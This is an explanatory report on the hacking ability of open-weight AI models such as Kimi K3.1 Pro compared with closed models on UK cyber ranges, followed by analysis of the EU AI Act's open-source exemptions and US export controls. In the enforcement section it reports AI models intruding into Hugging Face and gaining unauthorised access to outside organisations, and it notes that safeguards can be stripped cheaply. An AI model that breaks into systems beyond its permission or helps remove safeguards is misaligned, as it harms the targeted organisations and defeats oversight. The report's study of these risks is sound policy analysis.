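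The two institutes also used ExploitBench, a test from Carnegie Mellon University based on 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The model is told about a flaw and has to turn it into a working attack, earning credit for each stage. The last stage is arbitrary code execution, making the target run any instructions the attacker chooses. K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) gives an average of 76.2% for the top US models. K3 earned all its credit in the earlier stages and did not achieve code execution on any of the 41 flaws, while the best US models achieved it on an average of 20.

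K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The institutes had switched off the closed American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities. An ordinary customer would have got less help from those models, so their practical advantage over K3 for an attacker was smaller than the difference in scores.

The assessment was preliminary. K3's hosting arrangements limited which tests the institutes could run, and the institutes based its overall hacking rating on ExploitBench alone, which covers a single piece of software. The result on The Last Ones therefore matters more, because that test involved a different kind of work and also placed K3 between GLM-5.2 and the American models.

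K3 was strong at programming but weak at exploits. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that the cause may be distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced hacking requests, so Claude's answers would contain few good examples of such work. This explanation fits the scores but does not prove that Moonshot trained K3 on Claude's answers. If it did, the filters' protection was brief, because Moonshot's next model was much better at exploits.

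### What Moonshot removed from K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026 and published its weights in November. The *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with much more post-training, the later training that teaches a model to carry out tasks. The model also became better at hacking during this training.

Moonshot responded by removing security data from two stages of training and keeping the general programming tasks, according to *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026). The company had found that the model's ability to exploit flaws rose steadily as post-training increased. It traced the rise to security material mixed into the general data used in mid-training, a stage between a model's initial training and its post-training, and to a set of security tasks in reinforcement learning. Maier says nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose, though security tasks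 are at least close practice for it.

Moonshot then measured the effect on its own test of recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most servers. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint, and had three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual protections switched on. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, also gives scores for K3 and a rival open model from DeepSeek:

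| Model | Share of tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, released version | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the removal | 90.5% |

Without the removal, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. The removal reduced that gain by 9.5 points, about a sixth, and doubled the share of tasks K3.1 Pro failed, from 9.5% to 19%.

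Allowing three attempts may hide some of the effect. If all the tasks were equally hard and attempts were independent, the unfiltered model would succeed about 54% of the time on a single attempt, and the released one about 43%. Under the same assumptions, an attacker could make up the difference by trying more often, because the released model would solve about 94% of the tasks in five attempts, more than the unfiltered model solves in three. But some tasks are probably beyond the released model however often it tries, so extra attempts would recover less than this.

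Moonshot defended the release by saying that it did not want an open model to exceed existing hacking ability, and that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. It also argued that such ability should spread gradually and that open access helps defenders, such as teams checking old code that rarely gets a security review.

DeepSeek's score makes this argument stronger than the 9.5-point drop alone does. The unfiltered version would have scored highest of any open model on Moonshot's test, 4.8 points above DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, but the released version scored 4.7 points below it. On this test, the removal may have eliminated the added risk relative to existing open models. But that comparison depends on what DeepSeek had already published, a weakness it shares with OpenAI's comparisons for gpt-oss. Moonshot also keeps the test private, so outsiders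 cannot check it, and writing an exploit is only one part of an attack.

### The December 2026 result

On 8 December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared how Moonshot's K3.1 Pro handled a whole attack with how Mythos 5 did, a model Anthropic had released in June and kept under tight restrictions. The tests used three new cyber ranges with better security than The Last Ones. Both models had the same hacking tools. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards but tested K3.1 Pro as Moonshot offered it to any customer.

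*Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) describes the ranges. Doing Life is a small company network with antivirus software on every machine and weaker login methods disabled, and the model starts inside it. In Doing Life Advanced, the model starts outside the network without a password, and its only target is a vulnerable website. The machines behind the website run up-to-date software, and user accounts have fewer privileges. The third range, Zero Energy, has no deliberate weaknesses.

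| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 complete attacks, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10, average step 19 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | None of 10, best attempt reached step 21 of 23 |
| Zero Energy | None of 12 | None of 12 |

Ten attempts per model are too few to show that K3.1 Pro is better at hacking. Three successes in ten are consistent with a true success rate between about 7% and 65%, and two in ten with a rate between about 3% and 56%. The similar average number of steps is better evidence that the models are similarly skilled.

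K3.1 Pro did not refuse any of the tasks, and AISI did not have to modify it or trick it into helping. Moonshot's filtering of security data from training is separate from its refusal training, and does not make a model decline requests. An attacker who found K3.1 Pro capable enough would have no safeguards to remove.

Each successful attack cost about $42, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). If failed attempts cost the same, an attacker would spend about $140 per success on Doing Life and $420 on the advanced version. Failed attempts may well cost more, since the model could keep going until it used up its allowance of 200 million tokens. Even then, the price would not deter many criminals. In August, researchers at the security firm TeamT5 thought K3 was too expensive for hackers to run, but these figures give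 little reason to expect cost to limit misuse of its successor.

The $42 is the price of using Moonshot's hosted service, where Moonshot could in principle notice an attack and close the account. Running the model privately is much harder. Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro* page on Hugging Face lists 2.8 trillion parameters. Compressed to half a byte each, they would take up 1.4 terabytes, nearly four times as much as GLM-5.2.

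AISI stresses that the ranges had no human defenders or automated response and no penalty for triggering alerts. Both versions of Doing Life also contained a planted route for the attacker. A real company's security team might have noticed the intruder long before step 23. But many small organisations have no security team, and Doing Life was better protected than the network K3 attacked in July.

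AISI could test only the version that Moonshot released, so it is unknown how much better the unfiltered version would have done on the ranges. AISI also did not test exploit development. Still, the two sets of results are reasonably consistent, because the released model could hardly have kept up with Mythos 5 if filtering had removed most of its hacking ability.

### Why hacking is harder to filter out than biology

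Filtering works best on knowledge that a model cannot easily infer. The practical details of handling a particular virus appear in a limited number of specialist texts. A model not trained on those texts cannot deduce the details from general biology or run an experiment to find them.

Most of what a hacker does resembles ordinary programming. To fix a bug, a programmer reads unfamiliar code, guesses what went wrong, writes a small test and tries again when it fails. Writing an exploit takes the same steps with a different aim. Even if a developer removed every text about hacking from a model's training data, the model could still learn most of these skills from harmless programming tasks. The model also gets feedback on whether each attempt worked, so it can learn by trial and error during an attack, which a biology model answering questions cannot do.

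OpenAI's tests had similarly found that gpt-oss failed on cyber ranges mostly because of general weaknesses that also hurt its ordinary programming. K3.1 Pro's extra post-training was meant to fix such weaknesses. Moonshot reported that the model scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming tasks, which is within a point of Claude Opus 5.5's score. A filter strict enough to remove the hacking ability might also remove some of the programming ability that customers want.

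The difference between hacking and biology is one of degree. Hacking also requires specialist knowledge, such as how to get around a particular protection in an operating system, which probably explains part of Moonshot's loss of 9.5 points. Biology requires practical reasoning as well as facts.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied filtering for biology and intervened earlier than Moonshot did, by filtering the pretraining data, the huge body of text from which a model first learns. It found that this gives open-weight models safeguards that resist tampering. This is probably because training a model to refuse leaves its knowledge in place, so a little fine-tuning can expose it again. If the model never learned the material, anyone who wants to misuse the model has to find that material and train the model on it.

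Filters have to recognise the same information in many forms. The *Deep Ignorance* study included instructions for rewriting dense scientific documents as lectures that kept all the technical terms and data, and as multiple-choice exams. A filter that caught only research papers would miss the same facts in teaching material. Security knowledge is spread even more widely, across bug reports, software updates, programming forums and the code itself, and much of it is meant to help people write safer programs.

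Moonshot started with K3, which had finished its initial training, and removed security data only from the later stages, so K3.1 Pro kept whatever K3 had already learned about security. The filter's modest effect does not show that filtering from the start would fail for hacking, but hacking overlaps with ordinary programming, which is good reason to expect such filtering to achieve less than it does in biology. Moonshot's comparison also does not show how easily someone could restore the lost ability by further training, which is the kind of tampering *Deep Ignorance* was concerned with.

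### The frontier beyond K3.1 Pro

K3.1 Pro came out about four and a half months after Mythos 5, and its weights followed within two weeks. This is within AISI's July range of 4 to 7 months, so AISI concluded that the lag had broadly held. The release also answered the question AISI had left open in July, by showing that the large advances closed models made in spring 2026 reached an open model in no more time than earlier, smaller advances.

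The gap in ability between open and closed models can therefore grow even if the lag stays at five months. If closed models improve faster, they gain more ability in those five months, and each new open model is also a larger jump for anyone who relies on open models.

By December the best closed models had moved well beyond Mythos 5. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into the range where both Mythos 5 and K3.1 Pro had failed. AISI had spent five months building Zero Energy with a security firm, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had reviewed the design. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, says GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, typically in about 15 hours and for $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The models had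 to find a route that nobody had planned. They formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen a model do in its ranges before.

AISI switched off these models' safeguards for the test, and a setup error gave them more initial access to the network than AISI had intended. If AISI corrected the error before testing K3.1 Pro, the OpenAI models had an easier start. That seems unlikely to explain the difference between 12 successes in 12 attempts and none, especially as OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. K3.1 Pro might still succeed occasionally, because a model that succeeds in one of every ten attempts on average would fail 12 times in a row about 28% of the time.

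OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. A lag of 4 to 7 months would put the release of an open model of similar ability between mid-March and mid-June 2027. The NCSC expects such ability to reach open models during 2027. Both forecasts assume that the past pattern, which is based on a handful of models, continues. The latest advance may prove harder to copy, or an open developer may decide to withhold its model.

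### Time to prepare

AISI thinks the lag matters mainly because it gives defenders early warning. A new kind of attack appears first in a closed model, and defenders with access to that model have some months to find and fix weaknesses before anyone can download a comparable one.

This changes how to think about the marginal risk of a single release. If Moonshot had not published K3.1 Pro, another company would probably have matched Mythos 5 sooner or later. The harm that Moonshot added is then roughly:

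added harm = months by which the release came early × extra harm in each of those months

Withholding the model would have given defenders that much more time. If they had used that time to repair their systems, they would have prevented some of the harm. Otherwise, most of it would only have been delayed.

How much the time is worth depends on how fast defenders work. As an invented example, suppose that organisations repair a fixed share of the remaining vulnerable systems each month:

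| Share repaired each month | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 81% | 70% |
| 20% | 41% | 21% |

With three more months, quick defenders protect a further 20% of the systems and slow defenders a further 11%. Slow defenders would gain more from working at the faster rate for four months than from having three extra months at their own rate.

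Software companies seem to be using the time. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) quotes the NCSC's head, Richard Horne, as saying that major suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. The Linux kernel project alone had fixed more than a thousand in a month. These fixes protect only those who install them, and attackers can learn from an update where the flaw was. In Moonshot's own test, K3.1 Pro was given the source code and a hint, and it turned four out of five recently publicised flaws into working attacks.

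The NCSC therefore wants organisations to install updates within hours instead of days, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. It also advises them to disconnect anything that does not need to be on the internet, and to replace or remove old systems that they cannot update or monitor. This advice is not new, but many organisations have put off following it because doing so costs money and interrupts their work. A hospital, for example, cannot always replace an old machine within seven months.

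Another NCSC official, Dave Chismon, thinks AI will help attackers more than defenders because defenders cannot yet use it as freely (Martin, 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*). An attacker loses little if a model crashes the target, but a company that lets a model change its live systems risks causing an outage. Developers of the strongest closed models also often give large, trusted organisations access first, and a small company may spend that whole period waiting for its suppliers to act. An open model such as K3.1 Pro may be the first capable tool the small company can use to check its own code, but attackers get it at the same time.

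According to Martin's report on Horne's warning, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the number of flaws being found. That is an encouraging sign about the models available until then, but the report appeared on 3 November, when Moonshot was about to publish K3.1 Pro's weights.

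## The EU AI Act's exemptions for research and open-source models

Moonshot decided for itself what to filter out of K3.1 Pro and when to publish the weights. In the European Union, developers also have duties under the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024. Four exemptions free some research and open-source work from these duties.

The Act distinguishes an AI model, such as a set of weights, from an AI system, which is a product built on a model. A provider develops a model or system and places it on the EU market under their own name, whether or not they charge for it and wherever they are based. A deployer uses a system in their work. Most duties fall on providers. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act but left all four exemptions unchanged.

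### Research models and research before release

Article 2(6) exempts a system or model from the entire Act if its developer made it and put it into service "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". The exemption depends on purpose, so company laboratories can qualify as well as universities, but a second purpose, such as selling a product, ends the exemption. Under recital 25, an explanatory note reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, an ordinary AI system does not become exempt just because scientists use it.

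It is less clear whether Article 2(6) covers research weights that anyone can download. springlex's *Article 2 Scope* (2024) defines putting a system into service as supplying it to a deployer for first use, or using it oneself, for its intended purpose. This definition fits a model built for a laboratory's own experiments better than one published openly. A research-only licence helps show that the developer intended the model only for research, but the people who download it may have other purposes.

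Article 2(8), in the amended wording given in *Article 2 Scope*, exempts research, testing and development done before a model or system goes on the market or into service from all of the Act's duties. Other EU law still applies to this work. The exemption is especially useful to commercial developers, but it ends on release and does not cover testing in real-world conditions.

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) make this exemption narrower than it looks. They are not binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under the guidelines, a model counts as being on the market if its developer uses it internally for work essential to a product or service for others. The Commission also expects developers to notify it before training ends if they can foresee that a model will meet the threshold for the strictest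 rules.

### Open-source systems and models

Article 2(12) exempts systems released under free and open-source licences. A volunteer who publishes a program that uses AI to sort photographs would normally have no obligations under the Act. The exemption does not cover high-risk systems, such as tools for screening job applicants, or any system subject to the Act's bans or transparency rules. The transparency rules apply to chatbots and to tools that generate text, images, audio or video, so the Act still applies to most open-source products built on language or image models.

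Since 2 December 2026 the Act's bans have included AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. A provider breaks the ban if the system is intended to generate such material, or if it lacks adequate safeguards and such material is a foreseeable and reproducible result that users can obtain without significant technical modification. Providers must take reasonable steps to correct misuse they learn about, and what is reasonable depends partly on how they distribute the system, including whether the release is open source.

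This ban applies more clearly to someone who runs a "nudification" website on Stable Diffusion than to the makers of the add-on files that Hawkins and colleagues counted, because such a file is not obviously an AI system. The Act also bans deployers from using AI to make these images, but it puts no duties on people who use AI purely in their private lives, so criminal law has to deal with them.

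Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation for the authorities and give information to companies that build on the models. Article 53(2) exempts providers of open-source models from both duties, and a related provision exempts those outside the EU from appointing a representative there. The Commission normally counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps) and it can generate text, speech, images or video.

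Open-source providers must still have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training content, because published weights reveal little about either. They lose the exemption if they charge for the model, fail to publish the weights and basic information about its design and use, or use a licence that does not qualify. They also lose it if the model poses what the Act calls systemic risk.

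### Which licences qualify

Under the European Commission's interpretation of the Act, an open-source licence must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model. Licences that limit use to research or require further permission above a certain number of users do not qualify. A licensor may restrict uses that pose a significant risk to public safety, security or fundamental rights, provided the restrictions are proportionate and do not discriminate.

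The Commission did not assess particular licences. Applied to the models described earlier, its criteria suggest these results:

| Model | Relevant term | Does the licence qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | Non-commercial research only | No |
| Llama 2 | Separate permission for companies with more than 700 million users | No |
| Kimi K3 | Separate agreement for large companies that sell access to models | No |
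| Kimi K2 | Large commercial products must display the model's name | Unclear |
| Stable Diffusion | 11 forbidden uses | Unclear |
| gpt-oss | Apache 2.0, with no list of forbidden uses | Yes |

Kimi K2's licence term is hard to classify because the European Commission accepts requirements to credit the developer but objects to restrictions triggered by scale. Stable Diffusion's ban on exploiting minors looks like an acceptable safety term, but its ban on giving medical advice may be too broad.

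A developer that limits its model to research can therefore have more paperwork than one that allows any use, unless Article 2(6) exempts the model altogether. This difference makes more sense as a reward for openness than as a way to prevent misuse, which research-only terms have done little to stop anyway.

### The exception for systemic risk

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission can also designate a model below this threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent. A developer can contest the classification, for example by showing that its model is not among the most advanced, but not by arguing that its safeguards make the model safe enough to be exempt.

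Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk must meet all the documentation requirements, even if the licence is open source. They must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks throughout its life, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. A developer of an open-weight model has the same continuing duty as one that hosts its model, but is far less able to see or stop misuse.

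Computing power is only a rough guide to danger. For gpt-oss-120b, which took 2.1 million processor-hours to train, an assumed average of 400 trillion operations a second gives a total of:

2.1 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is less than a third of the threshold, though the Commission would also count computing used to generate any private training data. OpenAI's worst-case test may therefore have gone further than the Act required. A developer that trains a small model on a larger one's answers does not have to count the computing used to train the larger one, so the small model may gain considerable ability while staying well under the threshold.

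### From a university to a paid product

For example, a developer that trains a language model with 5 × 10²⁴ operations and publishes it under the Apache licence must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, but Article 53(2) exempts it from the technical documentation requirements. Because the model is below the systemic-risk threshold, the Act does not require the developer to study how criminals might use it.

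A university then fine-tunes the model to write persuasive messages, for a study of why people fall for fraud. It uses 10²¹ operations and publishes the result under a research-only licence. The Commission considers someone who modifies a model to be a new provider only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, it looks for a modification that used more than a third of the computing that trained the original:

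5 × 10²⁴ ÷ 3 ≈ 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations

The university used less than a thousandth of this amount. By that measure it is not a provider and has none of a provider's duties, even if Article 2(6) does not cover published weights.

If the university had used more than 1.7 × 10²⁴ operations, it could have become a provider, with duties limited to its own changes and data. It would not have qualified for the open-source exemption, because its licence allowed only research use. But a provider has to supply the model "in the course of a commercial activity". This can include giving the model away, though it is debatable whether it covers a university publishing its research.

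Next, a company finds a copy of the university's model that has lost its research-only terms through licence drift, and builds it into a paid marketing assistant. The company is now the provider of an AI system. It cannot use the research exemptions because it is selling the product, and it cannot use the open-source exemption because the product is closed. It has to follow the transparency rules, which include marking generated text as artificial. Any breach of the university's licence is a private matter between the company and the university.

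A marketing assistant is not normally high-risk, so the company does not have to meet the Act's requirement to monitor high-risk systems after sale. If the company sold it for screening job applicants, it would be high-risk, but the 2026 amendment postponed the main rules for such tools until December 2027. The company would then also need a written agreement with the model's supplier, setting out what information and help the supplier would provide. The Act exempts suppliers of open-source tools from this requirement, unless the tool is a general-purpose model. It is hard to see how such an agreement would work when the supplier is a university that published the model and has had no contact with the company.

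Finally, a customer uses the assistant to write fake invoices. The customer has committed fraud, which is a matter for the police. Only the company could have seen the requests, unless an inference provider ran the model for it. The company has commercial reasons to look for fraud, and other laws may give it legal ones, but the AI Act does not clearly require it to. The site that hosted the university's model is not a provider under the AI Act, because the Commission treats whoever uploads a model as its provider. The EU's Digital Services Act governs the site's liability for what its users upload.

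The Commission's AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, but a national authority would supervise the marketing assistant because different organisations made the model and the product.

If the original developer had instead used 2 × 10²⁵ operations, it would have to assess and reduce systemic risks, including those from later modification. The Commission reasons that a developer cannot foresee how modifications above the one-third mark will change a model's risk, which implies that the developer should consider smaller modifications like the university's. It would have some duty to think about misuse in advance, but it still could not see the customer's requests.

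### Modifiers above and below the line

Cursor's Composer 2 appears to be a rare case of a modification large enough to make its developer a provider. Cursor says its own training used about three times as much computing as the training of the Kimi base model, well above the Commission's threshold of one third.

People who strip a model's safeguards may use almost no computing power and still make the model much more dangerous. The one-third compute threshold is only indicative, so the Commission could treat them as providers on the ground that they had significantly changed the model's systemic risk. But its guidelines do not mention this case, and the Act might not reach the many people who share stripped models anonymously and without charge anyway.

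### The case for the exemptions and the gap they leave

The exemptions protect research that might otherwise not happen. The aims listed in recital 25 include supporting innovation and respecting freedom of science. A doctoral student cannot produce the documentation expected of a large company, and small developers also benefit from lighter duties. An argument for exempting open-source models is that they are more transparent, since outsiders can examine the published weights instead of relying on the developer's description.

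Some researchers think the protection is too weak. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the Act can apply to AI research despite the exemptions, and that it often fails to account for how researchers work. The uncertainty over published research weights supports this view. A university without a specialist lawyer may decide it is safer to keep a model private.

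Most of the gap in the example would remain if the EU abolished the open-source exemptions, so the opposite complaint, that they let dangerous models escape the law, is only partly right. Article 53(2) removes documentation duties, not safety testing, and a closed model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations has no duty to look for misuse either, unless one of the Act's narrower rules applies. Because of the exemptions, however, a company building on an open model may learn less about its weaknesses, and the authorities may have no representative to contact when the developer is abroad.

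The gap comes mainly from the computing threshold and the way the Act divides responsibility along the supply chain. Lowering the threshold would cover more of the capable models, but also many developers who pose little danger. Requiring companies and inference providers to monitor for serious misuse would address the example more directly, but it would increase surveillance of honest customers and would not affect anyone running a model privately.

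### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission's power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. It can demand information, evaluate models, order developers to reduce risks or recall a model, and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The unit responsible for evaluating models had 36 staff just before the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that by October the Commission faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement.

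The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of recipients at more than 30. Some requests concerned copyright and transparency, and *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (TIC's en la Web, 2026) reports that these went particularly to providers that had skipped voluntary talks or had not published a training summary. Open-source developers must publish that summary too, so asking about it is a practical way to start enforcing the Act against them.

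OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were among the recipients of the Commission's requests, so the Commission has begun to act against developers outside the EU. It has not published the full list, according to Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), a Chinese article on the law's treatment of unreleased models. It is unclear whether DeepSeek, Alibaba or Moonshot received a request.

The most prominent case concerns closed models and tests the limits of Article 2(8). The AI Office questioned OpenAI about its models' intrusion into Hugging Face, and Anthropic about a model that gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) reported that the office had found the companies' voluntarily supplied documents insufficient. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the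 Act covers models that escape from a test.

Huxiu argues that the Act leaves a loophole because a developer's duties begin when it places a model on the market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) replies that models never released to the public may still fall under the Act. The Commission's guidelines give this view some support, because they count certain internal uses as placing a model on the market. They also treat a model's life as starting with its main training run. But OpenAI found that an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the intrusion. If that model supported no product or service, OpenAI can reasonably argue that Article 2(8) exempted the test. That argument would be weaker if attacking a real company's systems counted as testing in real-world conditions.

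Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier warned on 11 September that the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). A recall could shut down a hosted model in the EU. For an open-weight model, it could stop the developer and European hosts from offering the files, but copies already downloaded would remain.

A developer outside the EU that ignores the Commission may still care about European customers. Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要* (2026), an article on European demand for Chinese models, reports that the engineering company Siemens is building Alibaba's Qwen into its software. Ofonagoro's *EU Agencies Test Chinese Open-Weight AI Models* (2026) reports that EU agencies are also evaluating such models on secure infrastructure. European demand gives the Commission some leverage, but restricting a popular model would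 also hurt European users.

A foreign developer can avoid becoming a provider by clearly excluding the EU from its model's distribution and use. If a company then builds the model into a product and sells it in the EU, the Commission treats that company as the model's provider. The authorities can then hold that company responsible, though it may know too little about the model's training to comply with the Act.

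Developers that placed a model on the EU market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply. This later deadline can apply to Kimi K2, which Moonshot released in July 2025, but not to gpt-oss, which OpenAI published three days after the cut-off.

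## Export controls and release rules in the United States and China

Export controls restrict what leaves a country, whereas the EU's rules apply to models that enter the European market. Cremean (2026) defines American export controls as federal regulations on the movement of goods, services, technology, information and money across borders. These controls work better for machines that customs officers can stop at a port than for files that anyone can copy.

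### How US law treats published weights

The Commerce Department enforces the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most commercial technology. A company may need a licence to send a controlled item abroad, or to share controlled technology with a foreign citizen inside the United States (a "deemed export"). Whether it needs one depends on the technology, the destination, the recipient and the intended use.

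US export regulations do not cover most published technology and software. Publishing means making something available to the public without restricting its further distribution, and posting it on an open website is enough. Weights that anyone can download and pass on are therefore largely exempt. The developer needs no export licence to publish them and does not have to find out who downloads them, even if some users work for companies that could not lawfully buy an advanced American chip.

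Meta sent LLaMA only to approved applicants and did not let them share it, so the weights did not count as published and US export regulations still applied to them. Meta did not necessarily need a licence, because most commercial software can be exported to most countries without one. But a developer that limits who receives a model can have more export duties than one that releases it to everyone, much as research-only terms can mean extra paperwork under the EU's AI Act.

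The exemption for published material lets scientists publish papers and programmers share code without checking every reader's nationality. The government can make exceptions, and since 2020 the regulations have covered certain computer files for making gun parts, even when posted online. A similar exception for dangerous weights would probably face a free-speech challenge under the First Amendment. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning applies less well to weights, because people don't write them and can't read them.

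### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, advised against restricting open weights for the time being. It recommended that the government collect evidence on their risks, evaluate it, and prepare to act if the risks grew. Like Kapoor and colleagues, it focused on marginal risk.

The Biden administration followed this advice in January 2025 with a rule on the spread, or "diffusion", of advanced AI. The rule controlled exports of chips and, for the first time, of some model weights. The weight controls applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises the rule for exempting models with public weights, which left most open development uncontrolled.

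The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one. Controlling a closed model would achieve little if foreigners could download a better open one, but the exemption meant that more closed models would become exempt each time a stronger open model was released.

The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the AI Diffusion Rule, two days before companies had to start complying with most of it. It told officials not to enforce the rule in the meantime. The exemption for published information is older than the rule and did not depend on it.

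### The order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Anthropic launched Fable 5 for general use on 9 June 2026, alongside the more restricted Mythos 5. On 12 June the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export either model to any foreign person, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the government feared people could get round the models' safeguards. Anthropic could not verify each user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all customers worldwide (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

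Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) called the order an escalation in the use of export controls. A customer of a hosted model sends requests and receives answers but never gets the weights, so it is debatable whether anything has been exported.

The department lifted the export controls in two steps. On 26 June it allowed Anthropic to release Mythos 5 to "certain trusted partners". On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that neither Mythos 5 nor Fable 5 needed an export licence any longer, according to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

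The order took effect within hours because every request passed through computers that Anthropic controlled, and the Commerce Department could reverse it almost as easily. If Anthropic had published the weights, they would have been largely exempt from the regulations, and even a new law could not have recalled the copies.

In November, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI later found comparable to Mythos 5 at hacking. About four months after Commerce lifted its order, people of any nationality could download a model with roughly the same ability that had worried Commerce. A similar letter to Moonshot could not have stopped this, because Moonshot is a Chinese company that had trained its own model.

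The order was also disruptive because access to the models was centrally controlled. The Commerce Department aimed it at foreigners, but American customers lost access too, including any who were using the models for defence. A company running an open-weight model on its own machines does not face the risk of losing access in this way.

### Voluntary review before release

An executive order of June 2026 took a lighter approach, providing for voluntary government review of models before release. Review is most useful at this stage for an open-weight model, because the developer can still delay publication or change the model. But developers can decline to take part, and foreign developers have little reason to show an unreleased model to the American government.

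The government can still test a foreign model if the developer offers it as a hosted service before publishing the weights. CAISI and AISI did this with Kimi K3 and published their assessment four days before Moonshot's deadline for releasing the weights. This gave defenders a short warning, but neither institute could delay the release.

### Where controls could still work

Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open-weight models, but only at the right chokepoints. A chokepoint is a point in a model's development or use where a government can reach a company that still has control. Advanced chips are one, because few companies can supply them. Chip controls may slow the training of the next model, but they don't affect models already published.

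Controls could also target access to leading closed models, because a developer can improve its own model by distilling them. Just Security's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* reports that Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, accused Moonshot of distilling Fable 5 to build Kimi K3. Kratsios also said that Moonshot had obtained advanced chips directly and through computing clusters in Thailand.

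It is uncertain how much Fable 5 contributed to K3, because the shutdown left Fable 5 available for less than three weeks between its launch and K3's debut on 16 July. Moonshot might have collected useful answers in that time, but most of K3's development must have come earlier. If such a short period was enough, Anthropic would have to detect distillation very quickly to prevent it.

Once a model is published, governments can restrict access to it only through the companies that host it. Just Security proposes using the Commerce Department's powers over foreign information technology, which govern what American companies use rather than what they export. The department could forbid American companies from hosting Chinese models or sending requests to Chinese APIs. It used these powers in 2024 to ban antivirus software from the Russian company Kaspersky, and in 2025 to restrict a whole category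 of Chinese technology in connected vehicles.

A hosting ban would matter most for very large models such as K3.1 Pro, which few attackers can run themselves. But attackers could still use foreign providers, and honest American customers would lose access too. Ordering hosting companies to look for hacking and close the accounts responsible would target misuse more precisely.

### The House investigation of Chinese models

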